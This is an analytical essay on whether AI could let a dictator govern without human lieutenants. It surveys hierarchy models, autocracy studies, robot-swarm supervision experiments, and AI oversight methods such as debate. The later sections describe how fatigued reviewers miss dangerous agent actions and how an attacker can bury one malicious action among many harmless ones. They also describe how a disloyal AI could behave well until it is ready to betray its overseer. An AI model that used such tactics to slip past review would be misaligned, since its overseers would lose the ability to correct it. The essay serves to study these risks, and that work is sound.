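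Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument and cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. Even if the refutation is sound, it answers only part of Williamson's case. Random checks give people a reason to work, but a loyal official who has misunderstood an order won't correct the mistake by working harder.

If penalties do not deter an AI agent, random checks would help only by finding faults that someone could then correct. They would find few faults in an agent that could tell a check from real work, like a clerk who knows the inspection day.

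Incentives for human officials also cost money. Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined the models of Williamson, Calvo and Wellisz, and Keren and Levhari, and let the organisation choose its wages, spans of control and number of levels. In the optimal hierarchy, pay and effort both fall from top to bottom. If the hierarchy grows while its technology stays the same, ordinary workers do less for lower pay, and top managers do more for higher pay. Good incentives therefore limit the loss of control but don't eliminate it. As his hierarchy grew, a ruler would have to pay more to the officials closest to him, who are also best placed to remove him.

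### Passing only the hard problems upward

A ruler might try to avoid delegation by having everyone report to him and wait for orders. Mookherjee's *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (2006) explains why economic theory seems at first to favour this. The Revelation Principle implies, with some further assumptions, that no system of delegation can do better than a centre that collects everyone's information and issues all the instructions, because the centre can always copy the decisions the delegates would have made.

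The result holds only if communication, information processing and complicated contracts require no resources, subordinates do not collude, and the centre can bind itself to rules in advance. Few of these conditions hold in a dictatorship, where subordinates conspire and no court enforces the ruler's promises. Friedrich Hayek similarly objected that the economists of the 1930s who thought a socialist planner could match the market had left out the main difficulty, the planner's limited ability to process information. AI could greatly reduce the resources needed for communication and calculation, but the ruler would still have to take in the results.

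Luis Garicano built a theory of hierarchy on this shortage of time. In his 2000 model, production generates problems of varying difficulty. Workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) explains that this lets experts spend their limited time on hard problems and saves the organisation from having to teach everyone everything. In 1924, the General Motors executive Alfred Sloan described his job in the same way: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted in Ide and Talamàs, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*).

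A ruler who works ten hours a day and spends three minutes on each decision can settle 200 decisions a day. If he has a million AI agents and each raises one decision a day, he can settle 0.02% of those decisions. To settle the other 999,800, he would need 4,999 more people who worked as fast and as long as he did.

If a ruler can make 200 decisions a day, the number of agents he can direct alone is 200 divided by the number of decisions each agent raises per day. If each agent raises one decision every ten days, he can direct 2,000 of them. To direct a million, he would need agents that each consulted him only once every 5,000 days, or nearly fourteen years. The limit therefore depends at least as much on how often the agents need help as on how hard he works.

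It is also unclear who would choose the 200 decisions that reach the ruler. An official who sorts the million requests controls what the ruler hears about, and could hold back the ones that reflect badly on himself. If the agents decide for themselves when to ask, they have to recognise the problems they cannot solve. An AI agent that produces a confident wrong answer will not refer the problem to the ruler, whereas a human clerk usually knows when he is stuck.

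### AI in the hierarchy

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add this kind of error to Garicano's model. They assume that AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers, that people must check its work, and that only people who know the subject can. The AI may do a task itself or assist a person, and a firm may use it among ordinary workers or experts, which makes four arrangements.

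In all four arrangements, the span of control narrows as AI improves, then widens. Suppose that in one of them an office has 100 clerks and 10 experts. AI takes over much of the clerks' work, and the office keeps 40 of them to check the results. Hard cases still come in, so it still needs all 10 experts, and the span falls from ten clerks per expert to four. As AI improves further, the office chooses its remaining clerks for their knowledge. They refer fewer cases to the experts, so the office needs fewer experts and the span widens. In the other three arrangements, the span narrows at first because the firm hires less knowledgeable workers, who ask for help more often.

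The span in this model is the number of human workers per human expert. Because it excludes AI systems, it can fall while each expert becomes responsible for far more work. A ruler in this early period could therefore dismiss many clerks while depending as much as before on his senior officials. Xu and colleagues warn firms against cutting senior layers too soon, because checking matters most in the early period.

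Ide and Talamàs also start from Garicano's hierarchy, but do not require people to check AI. Their AI agents can either work on problems directly or be the experts whom workers consult. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, and that every AI agent has the same fixed level of knowledge.

If the agents know only as much as ordinary workers did before, the most knowledgeable people start supporting the agents, and former workers move up to give advice. If the agents know as much as the old experts, the least knowledgeable people take their questions to AI, and the weaker experts move down into routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases because they can apply what they know through cheap AI agents.

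A ruler with expert-level AI could therefore replace his middling advisers, but anyone still more expert than the AI would become more valuable to him. He would have fewer lieutenants, each harder to replace. They would lose this advantage once the AI matched their expertise.

### The decision floor

None of these models directly answers how far AI could reduce the time that each subordinate takes. Alex Farach of Microsoft makes this the central question. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, supposes that each subordinate takes up a share c of a manager's time, and that this share falls as the organisation acquires more AI:

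c(K) = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK).

Here K is the amount of AI that helps with coordination, c₀ is the share of time that a subordinate takes without AI, and γ is how effectively AI reduces that share. The remaining term, f, is the *decision floor*, the human time per subordinate that remains however good the tools get, because some decisions still need a person. The largest possible span is S = 1/c. As K grows, the span approaches 1/f if f is positive and grows without limit if f is zero.

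If a manager without AI can direct ten subordinates, each takes a tenth of the manager's time, so c₀ is 0.1. With a floor of 0.001, each subordinate would take at least 36 seconds of a ten-hour day.

| AI in use (γK) | Span with no floor | Span with a floor of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 100 | 92 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 503 |
| 999 | 10,000 | 910 |
| Without limit | Unlimited | 1,000 |

With modest amounts of AI, the two columns are nearly the same. An organisation whose spans have grown from 10 to 92 therefore cannot easily tell whether they will level off at 1,000 or grow without limit. Rapid early gains do not show that the floor is zero, and a slowdown would be hard to predict. Farach's spans widen steadily from the start, unlike those of Xu and colleagues, because in his model checking AI never creates extra work for managers.

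Farach assumes the floors in his model rather than measuring them. He expects a floor because organisations reach points where work could go in very different directions and nobody can easily try the alternatives first. In a newsroom, AI can draft routine reports, but an editor still has to decide whether to publish a contested story. For a ruler, an order to fire on a crowd would be such a decision. A choice does not count toward the floor if several alternatives can run in parallel until one proves better.

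The closest evidence Farach cites is a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, which tests how well AI models choose between directions in software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0% of the time when it would appear only after substantial further work. But one model improved by 17.9 percentage points after training on such choices in engineering projects, which suggests the difficulty is not permanent. The benchmark does not report how well people would have chosen without knowing the outcome. Farach concludes that the benchmark motivates the idea of a floor but does not show how large a floor would be.

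Another uncertainty is whether the floor applies to each subordinate separately. In Farach's model, a fixed duty that takes up half of a manager's day halves the possible span but does not by itself cap it. A ruler who decides once what all his police systems should do when a crowd refuses to disperse spends the same time whether he has a thousand systems or a million. If every confrontation needs its own decision, his time limits how many he can handle. Copies of one AI system behave more alike than police officers do, so a ruler may be able to make more of his decisions just once. Farach warns that his model describes people who manage people, and that applying it to people who supervise AI agents needs a separate test.

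If people have to fill the layers below the ruler, differences in their floors, the least time each needs per agent, would affect how much power each holds. With enough AI, a lieutenant who needs 18 seconds a day for each agent can direct twice as many as one who needs 36. In one of Farach's numerical illustrations, the least skilled of twenty managers has a span of 10 and the most skilled has a span of 200. A ruler who gave each lieutenant as many agents as that lieutenant could direct would concentrate force in the hands of the ablest, whom the models of loyalty and competence suggest he should fear most.

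### Whether the intermediaries must be human

A limit on direct supervision supports the case for human lieutenants only with an additional premise. Set out in full, the reasoning is:

1. One person can directly supervise at most S subordinates.
2. The state runs on many more AI agents than S.
3. So intermediaries must supervise most of them.
4. AI systems cannot do all the work of the intermediaries well enough for the ruler to rely on them.
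5. So people other than the ruler must do some of it.

Williamson's and Garicano's theories support the third step but do not settle the fourth, which neither needed to state because every supervisor in their time was a person. In the control-loss example, a thousand intermediaries shorten the chain of command whether they are human or AI. If a ruler puts ten AI supervisors directly below himself, he can give each of them an hour of a ten-hour day, and his attention is no longer the obstacle. He then has to know whether those ten are reliable, which depends on how well AI systems oversee one another.

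Recent models disagree about the fourth step mainly because they make different assumptions. Xu and colleagues assume that people must check AI output, which guarantees that human experts remain in the early stages. Ide and Talamàs allow AI to fill the expert's role.

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) model an organisation that replaces a person with an AI system when the system costs less, after allowing for the risk of errors, legal trouble and reputational damage. They assume that the cost of AI capability rises no faster than that of human skill, and find that AI then leads to flatter hierarchies and wider spans of control, with middle managers especially likely to be replaced. People keep some posts if using AI in them carries greater risks.

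Banerjee and Singh leave out political behaviour, so a ruler choosing between a general and a machine would also have to consider the risk that the general rebels and the risk of a takeover involving the machine. The greater risk could differ from post to post, so a ruler might reasonably automate the tax office but keep a human commander for his guards.

Farach's floor, f, can be read in two ways. If f is time that only a human can supply, a state with N agents needs f × N people, including the ruler, no matter how many layers of AI it adds. With a million agents, a floor of 36 seconds a day per agent requires a thousand people, 66 seconds a year requires five, and 13 seconds a year requires only the ruler. These are the same three outcomes (many lieutenants, a handful, or none), and which one holds depends on the size of f, which nobody has measured. But if f is only the time that some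 competent supervisor must spend, AI systems can supply it, and the formula doesn't determine how many people a ruler needs.

A company may have to keep a person in charge of some decisions because the law holds someone responsible. A dictator can change the law, so the minimum amount of work he must leave to people depends more on what he dares to leave to a machine. If he insists that a person approve every arrest, he will need many trusted people to share the work. Letting the system make arrests by itself reduces the number of lieutenants he needs, but also removes one of his chances to notice that it is arresting the wrong people.

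## Evidence from autocracies on choosing and watching delegates

Nobody knows how much a dictator would risk delegating to AI systems, but there is a long record of how dictators have delegated to people. Political scientists have used personnel files, cabinet lists and archives to test whether rulers give up competence to get loyalty, as the formal models predict. Researchers cannot randomly assign subordinates to rulers, so most of the patterns they find have more than one possible explanation.

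### Who joined Argentina's secret police

The most detailed test comes from Argentina's last dictatorship. Intelligence Battalion 601, the army's secret police, directed the surveillance, detention and disappearance of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel compared the 152 academy graduates who served in the battalion with the rest of the 4,287 officers who graduated between 1947 and 1975. They scored each officer's place in his graduating class from 0 for the best cadet to 100 for the worst. They estimated how the chance of joining the battalion changed with that score, allowing for differences in age, training, army branch and home province.

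An average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he came from the top of his class and a 9% chance, 3.6 times as high, if he came from the bottom. These estimates are fairly rough, ranging from 2% to 4% for the best cadets and from 5% to 14% for the worst. A poor record raised the odds, but about nine in ten of the worst cadets never joined.

In the models of Egorov and Sonin and of Zakharov, the ruler picks mediocre people because he trusts them more. Scharpf and Gläßel add that mediocre people had their own reasons to apply. The Argentine army forced out officers it had repeatedly passed over for promotion, so a weak cadet needed another way to prove his worth. Secret police work was unpleasant enough that stronger officers avoided it. Serving in the secret police battalion also helped an officer's career. Its members stayed in the army 16 months longer on average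 than officers with similar class ranks from the same years, and they retired at higher ranks.

This makes the study weaker evidence about rulers' preferences than it first appears. A junta that took whoever applied, without considering loyalty, could have ended up with much the same battalion. However, when the battalion was new, its commanders tended to put the weaker officers in the department that carried out kidnappings and killings and the stronger ones in logistics or counterespionage, which suggests a deliberate choice. The study also concerns enforcers, many of them junior officers, rather than the few people at the top who could have replaced the junta.

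The same dictatorship rewarded competence in the regular army, where cadets from the top of the class were much more likely to become generals and most of those from the bottom left as mid-level officers. Inside the battalion, class rank did not predict promotion. Scharpf and Gläßel suspect that superiors who had joined because of their own weak records did not want able subordinates who might overtake them. A ruler can therefore value ability in one part of the state and do without it in another. Argentina's army had an unusually strong tradition of promoting on merit, so this division may be less clear in regimes that give commands to relatives or to a favoured ethnic group.

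If AI took over much of the regular army's work and the army cut officer posts, more officers would face discharge. The study implies that more officers would then volunteer for whatever unpleasant work the ruler still left to people.

### Rulers who keep the defence ministry

A defence minister is closer to the lieutenant of the formal models, because he commands people who could remove the ruler. Idi Amin often held the post himself, and Gehlbach credits Killian Clarke, Anne Meng and Jack Paine with documenting that this is typical of "big man" autocracies. The usual measure, used by Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), counts a country as having a defence minister only if someone other than its chief executive holds the post.

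Political Science Now's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* summarises a study of African regimes from 1960 to 2017, including 21 that began when rebels won a civil war. These rebel regimes seldom broke down and had fewer coups than other autocracies. They were also more likely to have a defence minister, usually a senior figure from the rebellion. The proposed explanation is that the leader and his commanders had dealt with each other for years before taking power, so they could believe each other's promises.

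Rulers who already trust their commanders are the most willing to appoint a defence minister, so the survival of rulers who appoint one does not show that the appointment made them safer. Rebel regimes may also last for other reasons, such as the rebels' control of the countryside and their political parties, both of which Meng and Paine consider in *Online Appendix for Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*.

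Other rulers leave the post empty or keep changing who holds it. Sékou Touré of Guinea had no defence minister for more than half his time in office, and those he appointed lasted less than three years on average. In Belarus, rotation has been more common than dismissal. Of the eight heads of its security police between 1994 and 2020, one retired and seven moved to posts such as defence minister, ambassador or head of a state company.

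Both practices make it harder for a lieutenant to build a following, but the ruler also loses experience, since a new security chief has to learn the job. If an AI system kept a ministry's records and routines and any newcomer could query it, a ruler could replace the minister every year and lose much less experience. He would still have lieutenants, but he would depend less on each of them.

### Armies that guard against coups

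Fear of a coup can also weaken an army in war. Thaler's *Stumbling Out of the Gates* uses interviews and archives to compare Iran and Nicaragua after their revolutions. Iran's new rulers inherited the old regime's army largely intact, and worried mainly about coups and then about domestic rebels. When Iraq invaded, only the hesitancy of its forces saved Iran's rulers. In Nicaragua the old army had dissolved, so the revolutionaries prepared for foreign enemies, and insurgencies developed inside the country.

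Nicaragua's leaders had no old army to fear, but their forces still performed badly for the first several years, which complicates the usual lesson about coups. The two cases fit the broader claim that new rulers prepare for whichever threat seems most urgent and neglect the rest. Both governments eventually corrected their early mistakes, so the amount of military effectiveness a ruler gives up for loyalty can change. A ruler who is losing a war has a strong reason to promote able commanders, including those who would direct his automated weapons, even if he would never have trusted them in peacetime.

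### Surveillance and the people who act on it

Rulers also try to watch the people they appoint. They set up rival security forces and punish disobedience harshly, but Scharpf and Gläßel note that such controls often fail with the secret police, who work in secret and are experts in counterespionage.

AI may make officials easier to watch. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa 2026) argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. Governments can now merge records once kept in separate systems, find the officials they consider disloyal and punish them in large numbers.

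Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats can observe far more than before, but that this has limited value because they still rule by coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. For example, someone still has to arrest a protester whom a camera has identified.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept files on a large part of the population. When protests spread in 1989, the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, ordered local offices to begin planned arrests, but they ignored him. He knew whom he wanted to arrest, so better surveillance of the protesters would not have helped.

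Better surveillance of the Stasi's own officers might have helped the East German regime. If one officer in a hundred refuses an order, a ruler who finds out can have the other 99 punish him. If sixty refuse together, the ruler may know all their names but have too few officers left to punish them. Nagawa's argument is therefore strongest when officials resist one at a time, and Lian's when refusal spreads. AI that detected the first doubts early enough could stop refusal from spreading by letting the ruler dismiss the doubters before they found each other.

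Officials may also resist being monitored. In 2019, local governments in China began abandoning software that had flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026).

Recent cases mostly support Lian. In Iran, the obedience of armed men mattered more to the regime's survival than AI surveillance did. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but women kept breaking it, and millions of people joined the uprising of January 2026. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* attributes the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, which may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

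Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that even in China, control rests partly on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. Recorded incidents of dissent there have kept rising as digital surveillance has grown. This doesn't show that the surveillance is ineffective, because there might have been many more incidents without it, and Carrozza and colleagues accept that it may be preventing some protests.

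### False alarms and who checks them

It is hard for the police to choose the threshold at which they act, and they must also check the resulting alerts. Anastasopoulos and Lian show that this checking takes a great deal of work because real conspirators are rare.

Suppose one citizen in ten thousand is a threat to the regime, and software classifies both threats and harmless people correctly 99% of the time. In a city of a million, it will flag 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 harmless people. If each alert takes an investigator one day, forty investigators will need a year to check them all. The table shows how these numbers change as the software improves.

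| Accuracy | Threats found (of 100) | Harmless people flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* concludes that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. The table supports a weaker conclusion, since software that is 99.99% accurate produces a hundredth of the false alarms and needs less than one investigator instead of forty. The stronger argument is that no real system will become that accurate, because people who know that software is watching them use coded language or leave their phones at home. A system that learned from last year's dissidents will miss those who have since changed their behavior.

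A ruler could also have a second AI system check the alerts. If it is also 99% accurate, and its errors are independent of the first system's, it will cut the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and miss only one more real threat. But two systems that learned from the same police files may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second check adds little.

Those files come from officials with interests of their own. When the central government demands stability, local officials may suppress alerts, and when it demands vigilance, they may inflate them to look zealous. Private suppliers have reason to overstate how reliable their software is. The ruler then gets precise figures based on distorted reports, and may trust them more than a minister's word.

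Local officials can also use the system for their own ends. During the pandemic, China gave each person a coloured health code, and a red one could bar its holder from travelling or entering public places. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. The software followed the officials' instructions, and access to it gave them a power over people's movements that its designers had not intended.

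China's central government has tried to keep some control over such settings. Since March 2022, it has required large platforms whose recommendation software could influence public opinion to file details of that software with the national internet regulator and update the filings when the software changes. The filings give the government information about how the software works, but the regulator's staff must understand them and decide which changes matter, so the ruler now relies on those staff as well.

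Niu (2026) finds a slower version of the same problem in imperial China, where the emperor kept formal authority while the capacity to govern passed to the people who administered for him. Niu argues that AI-assisted administration could have a similar effect, because it can make failures less visible without making them rarer. If an emperor heard of no famines, there might have been none, or his chancellor might have kept the reports from him.

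### If the enforcers were machines

The obvious reply to Lian is that all these regimes had human enforcers. Unlike drones, the Stasi officers who ignored Mielke could imagine living under the next government. Evidence that policemen disobey is therefore of little use in judging whether a ruler could rely on machines to make arrests.

Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, distinguishes between using AI to monitor a ruler's subordinates and using it to replace them. Lian's objection applies to monitoring, because people still do the enforcing, but it is much weaker once machines do the work. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and counted it as an advantage that nobody will arrest them. They also won't interrupt a broadcast with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did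 on Russian television soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Presenters are an easy case, because an editor can check every word of a script before it goes out, whereas a machine that breaks up a riot has to make choices that nobody has approved in advance.

Replacing human enforcers with machines would also make false alarms less dangerous to the ruler. Arresting harmless people is dangerous partly because their anger may grow until soldiers refuse to suppress it. A ruler whose machines always follow orders has less reason to avoid such arrests, and may set the threshold for arrest so low that the police system detains thousands of people to catch one real threat. He would still have to choose a threshold, but a bad choice would hurt his subjects much more than him.

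The rulers in these studies all had to delegate, so their behaviour is a guide to how a future ruler would treat any lieutenants he still needed, but a poor guide to what he would do if he needed none. Neither Amin nor Touré could have done without soldiers, but both went without a defence minister even though no machine could do the job. This suggests that some rulers would get rid of more people if machines could replace them.

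Gunitsky expects that even an automated regime would depend on a few engineers, who could delay or alter the warnings that reached the ruler. Russia has already made concessions to keep such people. When IT specialists began to leave the country after February 2022, the government deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. When it called up reservists seven months later, it fully exempted IT workers. It could not tell in advance which of them it would need, so it tried to keep them all. Argentina's junta could staff its secret police with people from the bottom of their class because kidnapping did not require much ability. A ruler whose security depends on software has less freedom to choose mediocre people, and may have to pay for talent that he cannot easily watch.

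## Experiments on one person supervising many machines

Even a ruler who cannot do without engineers needs fewer of them if each one can run more machines. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers began to measure how many robots one person could run. By then, some robots could work alone long enough to leave their operators with spare time.

### How to calculate fan-out

*Fan-out* is an estimate of how many machines one operator can run, from how long each works unattended and how much attention it then needs. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used a simple formula:

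fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

NT, the *neglect time*, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. IT, the *interaction time*, is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. NT/IT is the number of other robots the operator can attend to while the first one works, and the 1 counts the first robot.

Suppose a machine works for 60 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. The operator can attend to 20 others like it in the meantime, so the fan-out is 21. A machine that works for 480 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention gives a fan-out of 49. The second machine works alone for eight times as long, but the fan-out only slightly more than doubles because each interaction also takes longer.

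An operator who lets an AI agent work all day will usually have more to check at the end than one who looks in every hour. If checking time grew in proportion, from 3 minutes to 24, the operator could still run only 21 agents. If reviewing a day's output took an hour, the fan-out would be 9. Longer unattended work therefore helps only if review time grows more slowly than the work time. Fan-out also equals 1 divided by the share of the operator's time each machine takes, so Farach's decision floor would cap it.

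The formula gives an upper limit for identical robots that do not affect one another's work. The limit is lower for an operator who insists on high performance, because they have to return to each robot sooner. A ruler could similarly direct more machines by accepting more mistakes, such as wrongful arrests.

In practice, a robot may have to wait while the operator helps another one, works out what has happened, or fails to notice that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added these delays to a simulation of one person controlling several drones. The predicted number of drones one person could control fell by up to 67%, mostly because of delays in noticing that a drone needed help. Even when the operator handled only exceptions, it fell by 36%. Cuts of those sizes would reduce a fan-out of 21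 to 7 or 13. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also concludes that the older models are too optimistic, partly because they do not separate a robot's abilities from its operator's behaviour.

### Smarter robots and wary operators

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. Each player had 18 robots and had to find 10 targets. Earlier volunteers had taken their payment without trying hard, so the researchers had people race in groups of eight for cash prizes. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots working at any moment.

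| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The robots that could plan worked alone for longer, while the effort of dealing with each one stayed about the same. Easier mazes helped for the same reason. Making the bouncing robots five times faster reduced fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, because they ran into trouble sooner. An AI agent that does a day's work in ten minutes may likewise need a decision from its supervisor after ten minutes.

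The researchers first estimated neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but this overestimated how long people would leave them. Players often did not trust the robots to get around obstacles, so they redirected them early or gave them shorter tasks. A ruler who expects betrayal would probably intervene early too, and so would direct fewer machines than a more trusting person with the same equipment.

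Experiments with a few robots are also a poor guide to supervising many more. Olsen and Wood divide the time a person spends interacting with a robot into choosing which robot to help, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows.

A sudden change in the number of machines can also make the operator's task harder. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. After a small reduction, people often found the task harder than if the number had not changed. Hunt and colleagues point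 out that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems, so the experiment doesn't measure how many drones a person could direct.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best evidence that one person can direct a large group of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its teams sent small drones and ground robots through mock towns at army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines one team at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset, with no direct view of the vehicles, had to find and secure targets while simulated enemies and bombs disabled vehicles.

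Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, reached that level. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds.

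That average combines very different shifts. Several had fewer than 35 vehicles, while the largest had 140 real vehicles, shared between two commanders. During a demonstration for distinguished visitors, one commander had 91 real vehicles available and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. In that period, 16% of the estimates showed overload. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though enemies and flat batteries kept taking some out of action.

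The measure of workload is also uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. They expected visual demands to be a main part of the job, so the true rate of overload could differ considerably from 3%. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and used it several hours a week, so a ruler without such training might do much worse.

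Before each mission, the team prepared a plan with several phases. The commander decided when to start each phase, and could order further searches or attacks as information came in. The software usually chose which vehicles to send, and the vehicles planned their own routes and returned when their batteries ran low. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander selects a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football.

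Directing vehicles in groups greatly reduces the attention each one needs. One order at Fort Campbell was meant to send nearly sixty vehicles. If an order like that takes a minute to prepare, it uses about one second of the commander's time per vehicle. The simple fan-out formula doesn't account for this because it assumes the operator deals with machines one at a time.

The commanders had more trouble when they could not give orders to groups. In some early shifts, the software did not reliably separate real vehicles from simulated ones, so one commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand. A mistake could have endangered people on the launch site. The same commander reported being overloaded when position updates arrived half a minute late and the team was "flying blind". When the two commanders shared the final shift, one found the work easier, but the other found it harder, partly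 because they had to keep each other informed.

A single commander also had human help. A teammate told the commander which plans and tactics to use, while others watched for safety and replaced batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how a team in the OFFSET programme divided the work among five roles. The swarm commander set objectives and revised the plan, while a separate operator directly commanded the vehicles. A health engineer, a field operations officer and support staff filled the other roles. Better batteries could remove some of these jobs, but a ruler who gave the operator's job to someone else would again have a lieutenant.

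### When more human review makes things worse

An AI agent can reduce the risk of unattended work by asking a person to approve its riskier actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examined how often an agent should ask. The study simulated a reviewer who tires, rather than using human reviewers, and tested 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or releasing new software. Turan chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge, and labelled 83 of the 125 as too dangerous to run without approval.

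The simulation works as follows.

1. Fixed rules and an AI model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100.
2. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity, C.
4. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

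A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything goes for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

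Sending too few actions for review lets dangerous ones run automatically, but sending too many uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless ones, so that they later approve dangerous ones without noticing. The safest approach is therefore to send some actions for review, but not all.

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and does not show how quickly real people tire. The reviewer in the model also makes no mistakes at first, whereas even a rested person makes some. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites reports of users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests and stop paying close attention. Those reports support the general mechanism but not these percentages.

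Employing more reviewers could solve this. In the simulation, five people, each able to review 25 actions, could divide up the 125 actions and catch every dangerous one. A company could do this fairly easily, but a ruler would be bringing back the people he hoped to do without. The reviewers would also need to agree on what was dangerous. When Turan had AI models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one rated 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. A ruler who divided his reviews among several officials would therefore give each of them some control over policy.

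A better filter would let the ruler review less himself, though in this study a stronger AI model improved the risk scores only modestly. The filter also has to withstand deliberate misuse. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, then 50 harmless actions give the attacker a 40% chance of success. If it sends only 26%, the attack fails with fewer than about 100 harmless actions but still succeeds with enough of them.

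A disloyal official who sorts the ruler's requests could use the same method by sending him hundreds of routine requests before the one that matters.

### What applies to a ruler

The Fort Campbell exercise supports the idea that one decision can cover many machines if they all have the same task. A ruler who had to settle each confrontation separately would be more like the commander who had to pick out drones by hand.

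The goals at Fort Campbell were also much clearer than a ruler's. DARPA marked hostile people and bombs with printed tags that the vehicles' cameras could easily recognise. A ruler's police have to decide whether a crowd is a funeral or a protest, and the ruler may not know what he wants them to do. Adams and colleagues note that less reliable recognition might increase the commander's workload even in the military exercise.

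Mistakes at Fort Campbell were usually easy to reverse, since a vehicle disabled by a simulated enemy could return to action after visiting a medic. Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter limits on delegated authority. A ruler may be able to leave a tax system unsupervised for a month but not dare to leave an armed unit unsupervised for a minute, even if both make mistakes equally rarely.

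The longest shifts lasted three and a half hours, but a ruler may need to supervise his machines for decades. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to oversee it. They cite Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. After ten years of automated policing, a ruler might receive requests from fewer machines but also be less able to judge those requests.

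Finally, the robots did not try to deceive their operators. Measuring neglect time depends on the operator being able to see when a robot's performance has fallen. A stuck drone stops moving, but a disloyal AI system could keep performing well until it was ready to act against the ruler. If he never dared to leave it unattended, its neglect time would be zero and the formula would give a fan-out of one. He might need to supervise only one machine if it directed all the others, but he would have to watch it constantly and recognise a betrayal before it succeeded.

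## Experiments on using AI to oversee AI

A ruler who has to watch his most powerful AI system constantly could use other AI systems to help. The main methods of scalable oversight are debate, recursive reward modelling, weak-to-strong training, and written principles that an AI judge applies. Each method leaves a different task to the person in charge.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a judge decides which is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. A ruler acting as judge would only have to decide which system wins. If one system gave a false account of the treasury, its equally able opponent would have a reason to expose it.

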